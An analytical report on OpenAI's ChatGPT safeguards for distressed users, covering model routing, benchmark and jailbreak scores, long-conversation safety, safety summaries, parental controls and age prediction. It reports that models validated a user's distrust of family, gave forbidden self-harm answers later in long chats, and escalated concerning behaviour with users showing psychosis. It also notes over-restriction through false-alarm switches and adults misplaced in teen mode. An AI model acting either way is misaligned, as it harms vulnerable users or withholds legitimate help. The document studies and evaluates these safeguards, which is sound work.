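This could help in a long conversation. If safety training weakens because the model continues the pattern of its earlier replies, a model that first works out which rule applies might break that pattern. But its reasoning also draws on the conversation, and may go wrong for the same reasons as its replies. The model also cannot recall rules it never learned, and OpenAI was still writing its detailed guides to psychosis, mania and emotional reliance when it announced the routing, so GPT-5-thinking may have had little specific guidance on them.

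### The move to GPT-5 Instant

OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages on 3 October, the day it updated GPT-5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updated model performed "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on questions involving distress. Sensitive messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model, or the Auto setting that lets ChatGPT choose, so that help arrived more quickly. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a safety overview from the same month, describes the same arrangement and gives only speed as the reason.

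Routing now made little or no difference to people already using GPT-5 Instant. It mainly affected people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o. Some Auto users may even have received a fast reply to messages that the router would previously have sent to a reasoning model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, published in November, includes scores for all the models involved. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and the last from its jailbreak test.

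| Test (not_unsafe) | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.893 | 0.959 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.683 | 0.974 | 0.850 |

These scores support OpenAI's decision in September. GPT-5 Thinking did better on all five tests than the August version of Instant, which was then the default. The large gap on jailbreaks fits the claim that reasoning models are harder to manipulate. But GPT-5 Thinking failed more than half of the mental health test. Sending a user with delusions to this model would have reduced the risk of a bad reply, but the risk would still have been high.

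The scores only partly support the October change. On mental health, the new Instant model failed 5.6 per cent of the test cases, compared with 53.4 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and it was also far better on emotional reliance. But on self-harm, the concern that had prompted the August statement, Instant failed about two and a half times as often as GPT-5 Thinking on both intent and instructions. The earlier, more favourable score for October's Instant on self-harm intent, 0.933, would narrow the gap on intent but not close it. "Just as well" therefore understates the new model's advantage with delusions and overstates its performance on self-harm.

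The results also suggest that targeted training did more to improve the handling of distress on this test than the ability to reason before answering. GPT-5 Instant went from the worst mental health score to the best after OpenAI trained it on that subject. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the next reasoning model, improved to 0.684 but still scored far below the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

The ranking is uncertain because OpenAI's choice of test cases may have favoured some models over others. Test scores also don't always match results in live use. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking on the emotional reliance test, but OpenAI's early measurements in live use showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence. The card has no scores for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o users gained from being sent to either model.

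Based on these scores, the safest router would have sent messages about self-harm to GPT-5 Thinking and messages suggesting delusions to GPT-5 Instant. It would have had to tell the two types of crisis apart, and some people show signs of both. Speed also matters, since someone in acute distress may not wait for a slow reply. OpenAI did not say how much time the change saved, so we cannot weigh the delay against the additional failures on self-harm.

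### Missed signals and inherited conversations

A better model can help only if the router sends it the message. Suppose the original model fails 14.2 per cent of the time and the replacement 2.1 per cent, the respective rates for August's Instant and GPT-5 Thinking on self-harm instructions. If the router catches nine in ten dangerous messages, the overall failure rate is about 3 per cent. If it catches half, the rate is about 8 per cent, so half of the benefit is lost.

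The real loss could be greater, because this calculation assumes that the missed messages are no harder for the model than the others. Indirect messages are probably difficult for both the router and the model. When someone's risk emerges over many messages, it may also be that none of them looks serious enough to trigger a switch. A router that processes the whole conversation could in principle recognise the pattern. Eight months after the routing began, OpenAI was still announcing updates to help ChatGPT notice subtle or evolving signs of risk (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

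Even when the switch happens in time, the new model receives the old conversation. If GPT-4o has spent two hundred turns agreeing that a user's family cannot be trusted, the new model has to respond with those turns in its context. Laban and colleagues found that models kept relying on their own earlier mistakes after receiving better information. A different model might change course more easily, but the mistakes still appear in its context as the assistant's own words.

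OpenAI's fixed tests typically start from a long conversation containing an older model's bad replies, so they closely resemble the router handing over a conversation that has gone wrong. October's Instant model scored 0.944 on mental health in these tests, which is good evidence that a retrained model can recover from another model's mistakes, at least for one reply. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466, which suggests that the handovers OpenAI planned in September would often have failed for users with delusions.

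The switch is also temporary, so GPT-4o could take over again after one careful reply if the router no longer detected distress. The history would then include the careful reply, which might steer GPT-4o in a safer direction, but it would also still include everything before it. The user might also notice the model's manner change abruptly just after they said something painful. Some people could take this as rejection and learn to phrase their distress in ways that avoid the switch, which would make the router less effective for them.

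ChatGPT has also switched models for reasons unrelated to safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, users on the Plus and Go plans could send 160 messages in three hours before their chats moved to a smaller model. People who talked to ChatGPT all evening were among the most likely to reach that limit. The page does not cover what happened if such a user also showed signs of distress.

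The same page lists GPT-5.5 Instant's context window as 16,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 English words) on the free plan and 32,000 on Plus. GPT-5.5 Thinking had a much larger window, but only when the user selected it manually. A model that took over automatically late in a very long chat might therefore have had no access to what the user disclosed at the beginning.

### Users' objections to the switches

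Many of the people who complained in September were paying to choose between models and felt that OpenAI had overridden their choice. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children, and reported that subscribers could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it happened.

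The most detailed complaint came from a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which Lex had named Nexus, and used an AI model to help sort them. Lex used technical data to identify the model behind each reply. In one case, Lex sent two versions of a request to condense ChatGPT's last answer. The plain version went to the model Lex had selected, but the one that began with praise and used the name Nexus went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Questions about the chatbot's persona also triggered switches.

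The 48 exchanges show that the router sometimes acted on messages with no sign of acute distress, which is consistent with Turley's broader description. They are not enough evidence for Lex's conclusions that the router acts on any emotional or personal message and that its real purpose is to police relationships with the chatbot. All the exchanges came from one person's tests, and the two requests were not a controlled comparison, because OpenAI's router takes the surrounding conversation into account. Lex could see which messages triggered a switch but had to guess why.

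One would also expect a cautious router to raise frequent false alarms. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a router caught all of these and wrongly switched one in a hundred other messages, about 95 per cent of its switches would be false alarms. OpenAI might reasonably accept this, since a mistaken switch does far less harm than a missed crisis. But the false alarms affect users who did nothing to suggest that they were in danger, and Lex objected that OpenAI's explanation implicitly treated them as potential crisis cases.

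Another user, a Plus subscriber, wrote on OpenAI's forum that after a long discussion, ChatGPT switched to a more restricted GPT-5 and stayed there whatever the subject (*GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*). OpenAI's support staff attributed this to the safety routing test, while the user suspected a bug. The router could also have been working as designed, if distressing text earlier in the chat triggered a new switch for every message.

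OpenAI responded to the protests through Turley, who said the aim was to give answers that follow the Model Spec. He compared the switches to the existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models. He did not offer an opt-out. There is a good safety argument for refusing one, because the people most attached to GPT-4o would be among the most likely to opt out, and some of them would be the people the router was meant to protect.

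That argument does not justify leaving the switches unannounced. OpenAI could have kept the routing compulsory and labelled each reply with the model that wrote it. In August, according to The Decoder, ChatGPT had already begun showing the model's name to users who hovered over the regenerate button. Telling users the name when they ask helps only those who already suspect a change. Anthropic displays a notice and labels the reply when its safeguards move a Claude conversation to another model, though it does this for risks such as cyberattacks. A notice may be harder to word for someone in despair, who could feel judged by it, but a small label on every reply would not single anyone out.

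### Routing after GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after they protested. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still use the model through the API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own products. ChatGPT's router does not protect users of those products.

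OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by citing low usage. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. With around 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still have been hundreds of thousands, and the percentage was bound to be small because only paying users had the option. The retirement ended the dispute over GPT-4o by removing the choice that users had accused OpenAI of overriding. GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, the router's two named destinations, left ChatGPT on the same day.

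Later models made the original idea of routing less clear. GPT-5.5 Instant could still pass complex tasks to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and users could turn this off, but OpenAI did not present that setting as an opt-out from safety routing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began handling both quick replies and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro users in August 2026. OpenAI wanted a move to higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time. By 7 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol was starting to power every level from Instant to Extra High for paying users, and only the Pro option used GPT-6 Astra.

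Safety switching continued after these changes, at least for a while. In mid-October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that, for Plus and Pro users, Instant would no longer move to a higher thinking level for complex requests, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". By mid-November, OpenAI had removed this paragraph from the page. The removal may have been routine editing, so it does not show that the practice ended. Later that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* still said that older models might route organisations' requests automatically for safety.

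Neither help page identifies what triggers a switch or which model takes over. If OpenAI still followed its reasoning of September 2025, Astra would be the natural choice. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, and GPT-6 Sol did not. But OpenAI reserves Astra for its most expensive chat option. A switch might instead mean that the same model spends longer on its reply. The August system card doesn't show whether this would help, because OpenAI ran its safety tests only at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use.

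The scores on difficult conversations also don't measure the router, because OpenAI tests the models without the safeguards that surround them in ChatGPT. The scores show how a model responds once it receives a message. To evaluate the routing, OpenAI would need to report how many dangerous messages and how many harmless ones the router sends to the other model, and how often that model's reply is better than the original model's would have been.

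## Whether the safeguards now hold in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT could correctly refer a user to a hotline early in a conversation and then, many messages later, give a forbidden answer. To show that it has fixed this, the company would need evidence that late replies are now about as safe as early ones. Most of the scores for its retrained models do not compare the two, because they average over all the replies or cover only the last one. OpenAI has published two sets of results specifically on long conversations, in October 2025 and May 2026, and they are hard to reconcile.

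### The claim of 95 per cent reliability

In its 27 October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI first claimed progress in long conversations, a setting it had mentioned before. It had built a new set of challenging long conversations based on real-world scenarios, chosen because they were likely to produce failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations.

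A chart in the post compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 in long conversations where users ask for self-harm or suicide instructions. In the caption, OpenAI describes the October model as safer and adds that "its safety holds up better over long conversations". This implies that the August model's safeguards also weakened in long conversations, so the problem was not confined to GPT-4o. The October model could still become less safe as a conversation grows, but more slowly than the August model.

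OpenAI does not say in the text how many conversations the test contained. If there were 40 and the model passed 38, the score would be 95 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent. With 1,000 conversations, the range would narrow to about 93 to 96 per cent. OpenAI also does not say how long the conversations were, so "longer" could mean 20 turns or 500.

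OpenAI also did not define reliability. If 95 per cent of replies were safe and failures were independent, someone who kept asking for instructions would have a better than even chance of getting an unsafe reply within 14 attempts. The model would be far safer if 95 per cent of whole conversations had no unsafe replies. For conversations of 50 replies, that would mean roughly one unsafe reply in a thousand.

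A third reading, probably the right one, is that the score covers only the final reply in each conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says the company's standard evaluations grade only that reply. If the October test worked the same way, the model's final reply was safe in at least 95 per cent of the conversations, but earlier replies could have been unsafe without lowering the score.

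The figure is also surprisingly high. In the same post, OpenAI reported 91 per cent compliance for the October model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and one would expect a lower score on long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The long conversations may have been easier in another respect, for example if they contained direct requests for instructions, which are easier to recognise than hints. OpenAI may also have graded them by a looser standard than full compliance with its guides.

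Training could have raised the score too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on testing chatbots for mental health safety, warns that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful for assessing models once developers have trained them on it. OpenAI did not say whether its training data included the long conversations or very similar ones.

OpenAI left the long-conversation test out of the system card addendum published the same day. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant do not include it either, so readers cannot tell whether those models kept the October model's improvement. OpenAI could also have broken down its measurements of live use by conversation length but did not, so the fall in non-compliant replies about self-harm and suicide could be much smaller in long conversations than the 65 per cent it estimated overall.

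### Tests that start from bad replies

The offline tests that OpenAI described in the GPT-5.1 card also typically use very long conversations, but these already contain an older model's bad replies. The published self-harm scores therefore at least partly measure performance in long conversations. They are less favourable than the October claim, since the October model scored below 95 per cent in both self-harm categories in November's scoring. Because the conversation history is fixed, OpenAI can compare how well several models recover from the same mistakes.

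However, the design mixes two possible causes of failure. A model may give an unsafe answer because the conversation is very long or because the assistant's previous reply was unsafe, which could have the same effect even in the third turn. OpenAI could separate these causes by replacing the older model's unsafe replies with safe ones of similar length and leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the model still failed more often than when given only the final message, unsafe replies in the history could not be the reason. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

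A test that starts from a fixed history also doesn't measure how often the new model would have got into that position. Suppose one model makes a first mistake in 1 per cent of long conversations and recovers half the time, while another makes one in 20 per cent and recovers nine times in ten. The second would score much better on OpenAI's test, but it would fail to recover in 2 per cent of long conversations, compared with 0.5 per cent for the first, and would give many more users at least one bad reply.

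OpenAI's later simulated conversations can reveal a first mistake and, according to the company, problems that appear only over a long exchange. But OpenAI reports only an average over all the replies, and the same number of failures would give the same average whether they were spread evenly or all came at the end. Since OpenAI already grades each reply, it could publish separate scores for early and late ones.

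The GPT-5.5 Instant card also reports tests in which a simulated attacker tries to get around the model's refusals, adapting and escalating over several turns. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, though it was still revising the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive". A person in crisis who is determined to obtain instructions may similarly rephrase a request many times.

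### Reading a request in the light of earlier messages

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced two changes to how ChatGPT handles risk that emerges gradually. For the first, it worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and further train the model to interpret requests in the light of earlier warning signs. For example, someone might write that they see no reason to go on, spend two hours on other subjects and then ask for help finding a new home for their dog. The request would not be alarming on its own, but given the earlier message, ChatGPT ought to ask whether the person is safe and guide them towards support.

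The dog example differs somewhat from the fault OpenAI admitted in August 2025, in which the model detects the danger but later gives an answer it should have withheld. Here the model may follow all its rules and still miss the link between the request and a risk of suicide. Both failures become more likely when a warning is far back in the conversation, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

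The training covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional reliance. For those, ChatGPT still depended on its earlier retraining. The new training was therefore not aimed at conversations like the one Allan Brooks had. His delusion grew over three weeks, and he showed no sign of intending to hurt anyone.

### Safety summaries

The second change was the safety summary, a short factual note about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI introduced it almost nine months after the August statement to address cases where someone mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another.

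A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI says it creates them only for rare, high-risk situations, keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, advised on when to create the notes, how much of the earlier conversation may matter and how long the model should consider it.

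OpenAI published none of the resulting rules. "Limited time" could mean a day or several months. According to his parents, Adam Raine first mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about four months before he died. A note that expired after a week would not have linked that disclosure to his later conversations unless new warning signs had led to new notes. A note kept for months could be useful for longer, but it might also affect how ChatGPT treats someone who has recovered.

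OpenAI distinguishes the summaries from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises replies, and users cannot avoid them by turning that memory off. According to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, disabling memory and personalisation does not disable safety features that draw on earlier conversations, even in temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history. There is a good reason for the rule, since someone planning suicide might choose a temporary chat because it seems private. But people may not expect what they wrote elsewhere to influence a chat with personalisation switched off.

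On the same page, OpenAI sets a 30-day limit on copies of temporary chats kept for safety reasons, but does not apply it to the summaries. OpenAI also does not explain, there or in the May post, whether users can read, correct or delete a summary about themselves.

Correcting the summaries would matter because some are probably wrong. A summary could wrongly describe a personal crisis when a novelist asks for help with a suicidal character or a nurse asks about a patient. OpenAI tested for such errors in more than 4,000 evaluations, in which the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. It did not say who gave the scores or what each point on the scale meant.

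An average of 4.34 could mean that about a third of the summaries were fully accurate and the rest had a minor flaw (all 5s and 4s), or that about one in six was seriously wrong and the rest were fully accurate (all 1s and 5s). The real distribution was probably somewhere in between, but the share of low scores would be more informative than the average.

OpenAI also tested whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse. Replies were broadly comparable, and users showed no meaningful preference between those written with and without summaries. This is somewhat reassuring for people with an old or mistaken note who only want help with a recipe. It is less relevant to the novelist, because ChatGPT might respond to later questions about the same character with unnecessary caution.

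OpenAI has since applied similar reasoning to computer security. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on users who ask about a company's software weaknesses in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI said its new system could detect such patterns without access to sensitive customer data. Its May post did not describe any comparable protection for the mental health summaries.

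### What a 50 per cent improvement means

OpenAI tested the May changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported that performance within long single conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others.

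OpenAI gave no scores from before or after the changes, and "improved by 50%" can mean at least three things. The most natural reading is that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large. Since the new share cannot exceed 100 per cent, the old share was at most about 67 per cent (100 divided by 1.5). If OpenAI meant a gain of 50 percentage points, the old share was at most 50 per cent. The table applies both calculations to all four results.

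| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting score, if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting score, if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |

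These are upper limits, and the actual starting scores may have been much lower. A rise from 20 to 30 per cent would also be a relative improvement of 50 per cent, but the model would still fail in most of the test conversations.

Third, OpenAI may have meant a reduction in failures. Halving failures could raise a model's score from 90 to 95 per cent, or from 40 to 70, so this reading puts no limit on the starting score. It fits OpenAI's wording less well, because the company wrote of improvement in "safe-response performance" and defined its measure by safe responses.

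The natural reading is that the model OpenAI started from failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Yet in October 2025 the company had claimed over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations. A model that scored 95 per cent could improve by only about 5 per cent in relative terms, so the two results cannot describe the same model on the same test.

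The most likely explanation is that the May test was harder. The October 2025 chart covered users who ask for instructions, whereas the May conversations contained requests whose danger became clear only from earlier messages. A model might refuse 95 per cent of explicit requests late in a conversation and still miss half of the disguised ones. The standard of success may also have changed. A reply can avoid disallowed content without giving the "intended safe response", for instance by answering the question about the dog.

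Another possibility is that a later model was less reliable than the October model. OpenAI did not identify the starting model for the single-conversation results, and its other self-harm scores had risen and fallen between releases. If the reported improvement refers to a reduction in failures, there is no conflict, since halving the failures of a model that is 95 per cent reliable makes it 97.5 per cent reliable. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing four pairs of scores.

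If the harder test explains the difference, the October claim was accurate but narrow. Readers could easily have taken "over 95% reliability in longer conversations" to mean that ChatGPT was nearly always safe in them. OpenAI's later test suggests that ChatGPT was often unsafe when people disclosed their distress gradually.

In OpenAI's simulated conversations, the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant gave only about 8 per cent fewer unsafe replies about self-harm than the original version. OpenAI did not say whether the update included all of the changes in the May post, and the simulations may contain few disguised requests. Still, the results suggest that a large gain on a test built for a particular weakness may be small in other conversations about the same subject.

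### Independent tests in longer conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested GPT-5 and later models in multi-turn conversations, but with far fewer turns than Adam's or Brooks's. The first major test after the October update came from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on conditions that commonly affect teenagers, from anxiety to psychosis. The researchers tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, on teen accounts with parental controls.

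The testers found that the chatbots often responded appropriately to a single clear message about mental health, and that their handling of explicit suicide and self-harm content had improved significantly. But in longer conversations their performance "degraded dramatically", as safeguards weakened and the chatbots missed clues and became distracted by side issues. Common Sense Media asked the companies to fix this. In a separate assessment, it also concluded that ChatGPT becomes less safe in extended conversations.

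This directly contradicts the impression OpenAI had given less than three weeks earlier, but it is only limited evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. The simulated teenagers made explicit statements in the short tests, but in the long ones they communicated indirectly and their symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots may therefore have done worse because the messages were vaguer, not because the conversations were longer. Common Sense Media also gave no failure rate in its main findings and described the decline for the four products together, so the findings cannot be compared with OpenAI's 95 per cent.

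In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots' behaviour changed from turn to turn. They had a language model play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action. The simulated users talked to nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored every reply for concerning behaviour, from 1 for none to 10 for clearly harmful.

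GPT-5 averaged 3.02 across its conversations, the second-lowest score of the nine models, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. But concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. The researchers tested this rise across all nine models together, so the result does not give a rate of decline for GPT-5 alone. The simulated user was also trying to provoke a failure and could adjust its approach with every turn, so some of the rise may reflect more effective provocation instead of weaker safeguards.

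To deal with that problem, the researchers ran a second experiment. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, let the conversation continue, and compared the result with a continuation from the original reply. The model's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and the difference lasted for the following five turns without fading significantly. OpenAI has published no evidence this strong that one bad reply makes later ones worse in conversations about mental health. Catching the first lapse can therefore make later replies safer too.

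The scores came from a language model. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the model's, compared with 0.41 between one clinician and another. The model's ratings were about as consistent with the clinicians' as the clinicians' were with each other, although neither correlation is high. The researchers accessed GPT-5 through the API, so the tests did not include the router, classifiers and other protections in ChatGPT.

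Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT itself in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. Between 20 July and 5 August 2026, they tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the ordinary consumer product, along with Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. They wrote eight five-message sequences in which a user's risk of suicide rises from general distress to an emergency, and four in which the user is very upset but not suicidal. Three experts decided in advance by which message a chatbot should direct the suicidal user to suitable help.

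The researchers presented each sequence in three ways. In the first, they sent each message in a new chat. In the second, each new chat contained all the user's messages so far, with an instruction to consider them together. In the third, the messages formed one continuous conversation that included the chatbot's replies, as in normal use. Together, the three chatbots intervened in time in 10 of 24 cases with isolated messages, 21 with the collected messages and 12 in continuous conversation.

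ChatGPT did not show the same drop. It intervened in time in 18 of its 24 cases overall. Across the eight sequences, it did so once more in continuous conversation than with the collected messages, and the published totals imply that it succeeded in at least six of the eight continuous conversations. This is the most encouraging independent result for ChatGPT, because it apparently used the user's earlier messages without any special instruction.

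The result also rests on only eight sequences, so one changed outcome moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the differences between chatbots as exploratory. The messages were fixed, so the simulated user ignored any question that ChatGPT asked. The researchers had switched off persistent memory, but according to OpenAI's help page this does not disable safety context from earlier chats. If they reused an account, that context may have affected ChatGPT's replies to messages that were meant to be isolated.

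The results for the other two chatbots lend some support to the idea behind safety summaries. Both did better when the researchers put the warning signs side by side, roughly as a summary does, than when the signs were scattered through a conversation. But collecting the messages may also have caused more false alarms. In the four sequences without suicidal intent, the chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 21.7 per cent of replies to the collected messages and 11.7 per cent of replies to isolated ones, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

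*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations. It simulated 90 of them, each up to 20 turns long, including 30 with GPT-5. The researchers tested whether a language model could grade the conversations as clinicians would, and found that it agreed closely with the clinicians' consensus. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health company that developed the test. They rated each conversation as a whole, so the results do not separate early replies from late ones.

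What a grader sees can affect whether a test detects degradation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions (2025)* gave the grader each message and reply with a description of the user's situation, but withheld the rest of the conversation so that the model's earlier behaviour would not influence the grading of its latest reply. This method suits comparisons of early and late replies, but it can miss harm that builds up over many replies that each seem acceptable.

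Among the studies that state a limit, the longest conversations had 20 turns, and the only one of these studies to use ChatGPT itself stopped at five. Researchers could use simulated users to run much longer conversations, at greater cost. Weilnhammer and colleagues have published their code and data, so others could raise the limit from ten turns to several hundred and check whether concerning behaviour keeps rising, levels off or falls.

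## Parental controls, age prediction and trusted contacts

OpenAI has introduced parental controls, a system that estimates users' ages, and alerts to a parent or friend. These measures could limit the harm from unsafe replies by reducing the number of vulnerable people who get into long conversations, or by bringing in another person when a conversation becomes dangerous. They do not stop the model's safety training from weakening as a conversation grows, and OpenAI has not shown that ChatGPT's late replies are now as safe as its early ones.

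### Linking a parent's account to a teenager's

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. It launched them on 29 September and described them in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch post. A parent sends an invitation, and the teenager must accept it before the accounts are linked. Teenagers, who must be at least 13, can also invite a parent. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, one adult could link to several teenagers, but each teenager could link to only one adult at a time, so if the parents lived apart, only one could receive alerts.

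Linking a parent's account to a teenager's automatically adds content protections. ChatGPT should then show the teenager less graphic material, fewer viral challenges and fewer extreme beauty ideals, and limit sexual, romantic and violent roleplay. The parent can turn these protections off, but the teenager cannot.

At launch, parents could also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off voice mode, memory and image generation. They could stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI later added controls over study mode, connected health data and some online tools. Most features are on by default, but quiet hours are off, so a parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the filter and the alerts but leaves ChatGPT available all night.

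Quiet hours can interrupt a conversation that would otherwise last all night, but the teenager can return to the same chat the next day. Turning off memory should keep saved personal details out of new chats. OpenAI doesn't list a setting that limits the length of a single chat.

Parents cannot read a teenager's conversations or follow their activity in real time, and OpenAI's support staff will not give them a transcript even after an alert. This privacy may make teenagers more willing to link their accounts, but it also means parents cannot notice a growing attachment to ChatGPT from the controls alone.

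Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent is told but stops receiving alerts. A teenager can therefore switch off the alerts to hide a crisis, although this may prompt the parent to ask why.

### How an alert reaches a parent

An automated system looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines any case it flags. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that the reviewers are full-time employees and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the teenager's message.

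The notification describes the type of concern and may include advice on getting help, but it does not quote the conversation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. In August it added alerts about possible eating disorders.

In August 2025, OpenAI had not described any such review for users at risk of suicide. If the Raines' account had been linked to their son's, the flags that they allege OpenAI ignored could have led to an alert on their phones, provided that reviewers judged the flags serious enough.

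Reviewers examine only what the automated system has flagged, so they can discard false alarms but cannot catch cases it missed. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent. It did not estimate how often the system would raise false alarms or miss real danger.

OpenAI has been less clear about what happens when no parent responds. In *Building towards age prediction*, published on 16 September 2025, it wrote that it might involve the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. At launch two weeks later, it was still working out when and how to do so. Its guidance as of October 2026 tells parents to call emergency services if a child is in immediate danger, but does not mention OpenAI calling them.

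### Age prediction

Parental controls protect only teenagers whose families set them up. To protect other teenagers, OpenAI has to know which users are under 18, but users can enter a false date of birth. On 16 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would build a system to estimate users' ages.

Sam Altman set out the reasons the same day in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and that adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they wish within broad limits. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. For example, he wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. This rule makes it harder to disguise a request as fiction, but it is also in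 tension with the clinical case for letting a distressed person talk.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, except in the European Union, where it planned to start within weeks to meet regional requirements. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the system uses: how long an account has existed, when the user is typically active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they have given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics users discuss.

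When the age prediction is uncertain, the system treats the user as under 18. It can override the date of birth on the account and move someone from the adult experience to the teen one. OpenAI then sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age.

An adult misclassified by the system can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

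OpenAI gave no error rates when it launched its age prediction system. The best available figure comes from *Wall Street Journal* reporting, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times, the system reportedly classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across all of them would give about 12 million the adult experience. The figure does not come from a published test, and the system may have improved since.

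Age prediction can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in teen mode and saw verification as an invasion of their privacy. Without a published error rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common this is. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users, even a 5 per cent error rate would mean that 35 million of them had to verify their age or accept a restricted service. As with the self-harm classifiers, a lower threshold would catch more teenagers but also restrict more adults.

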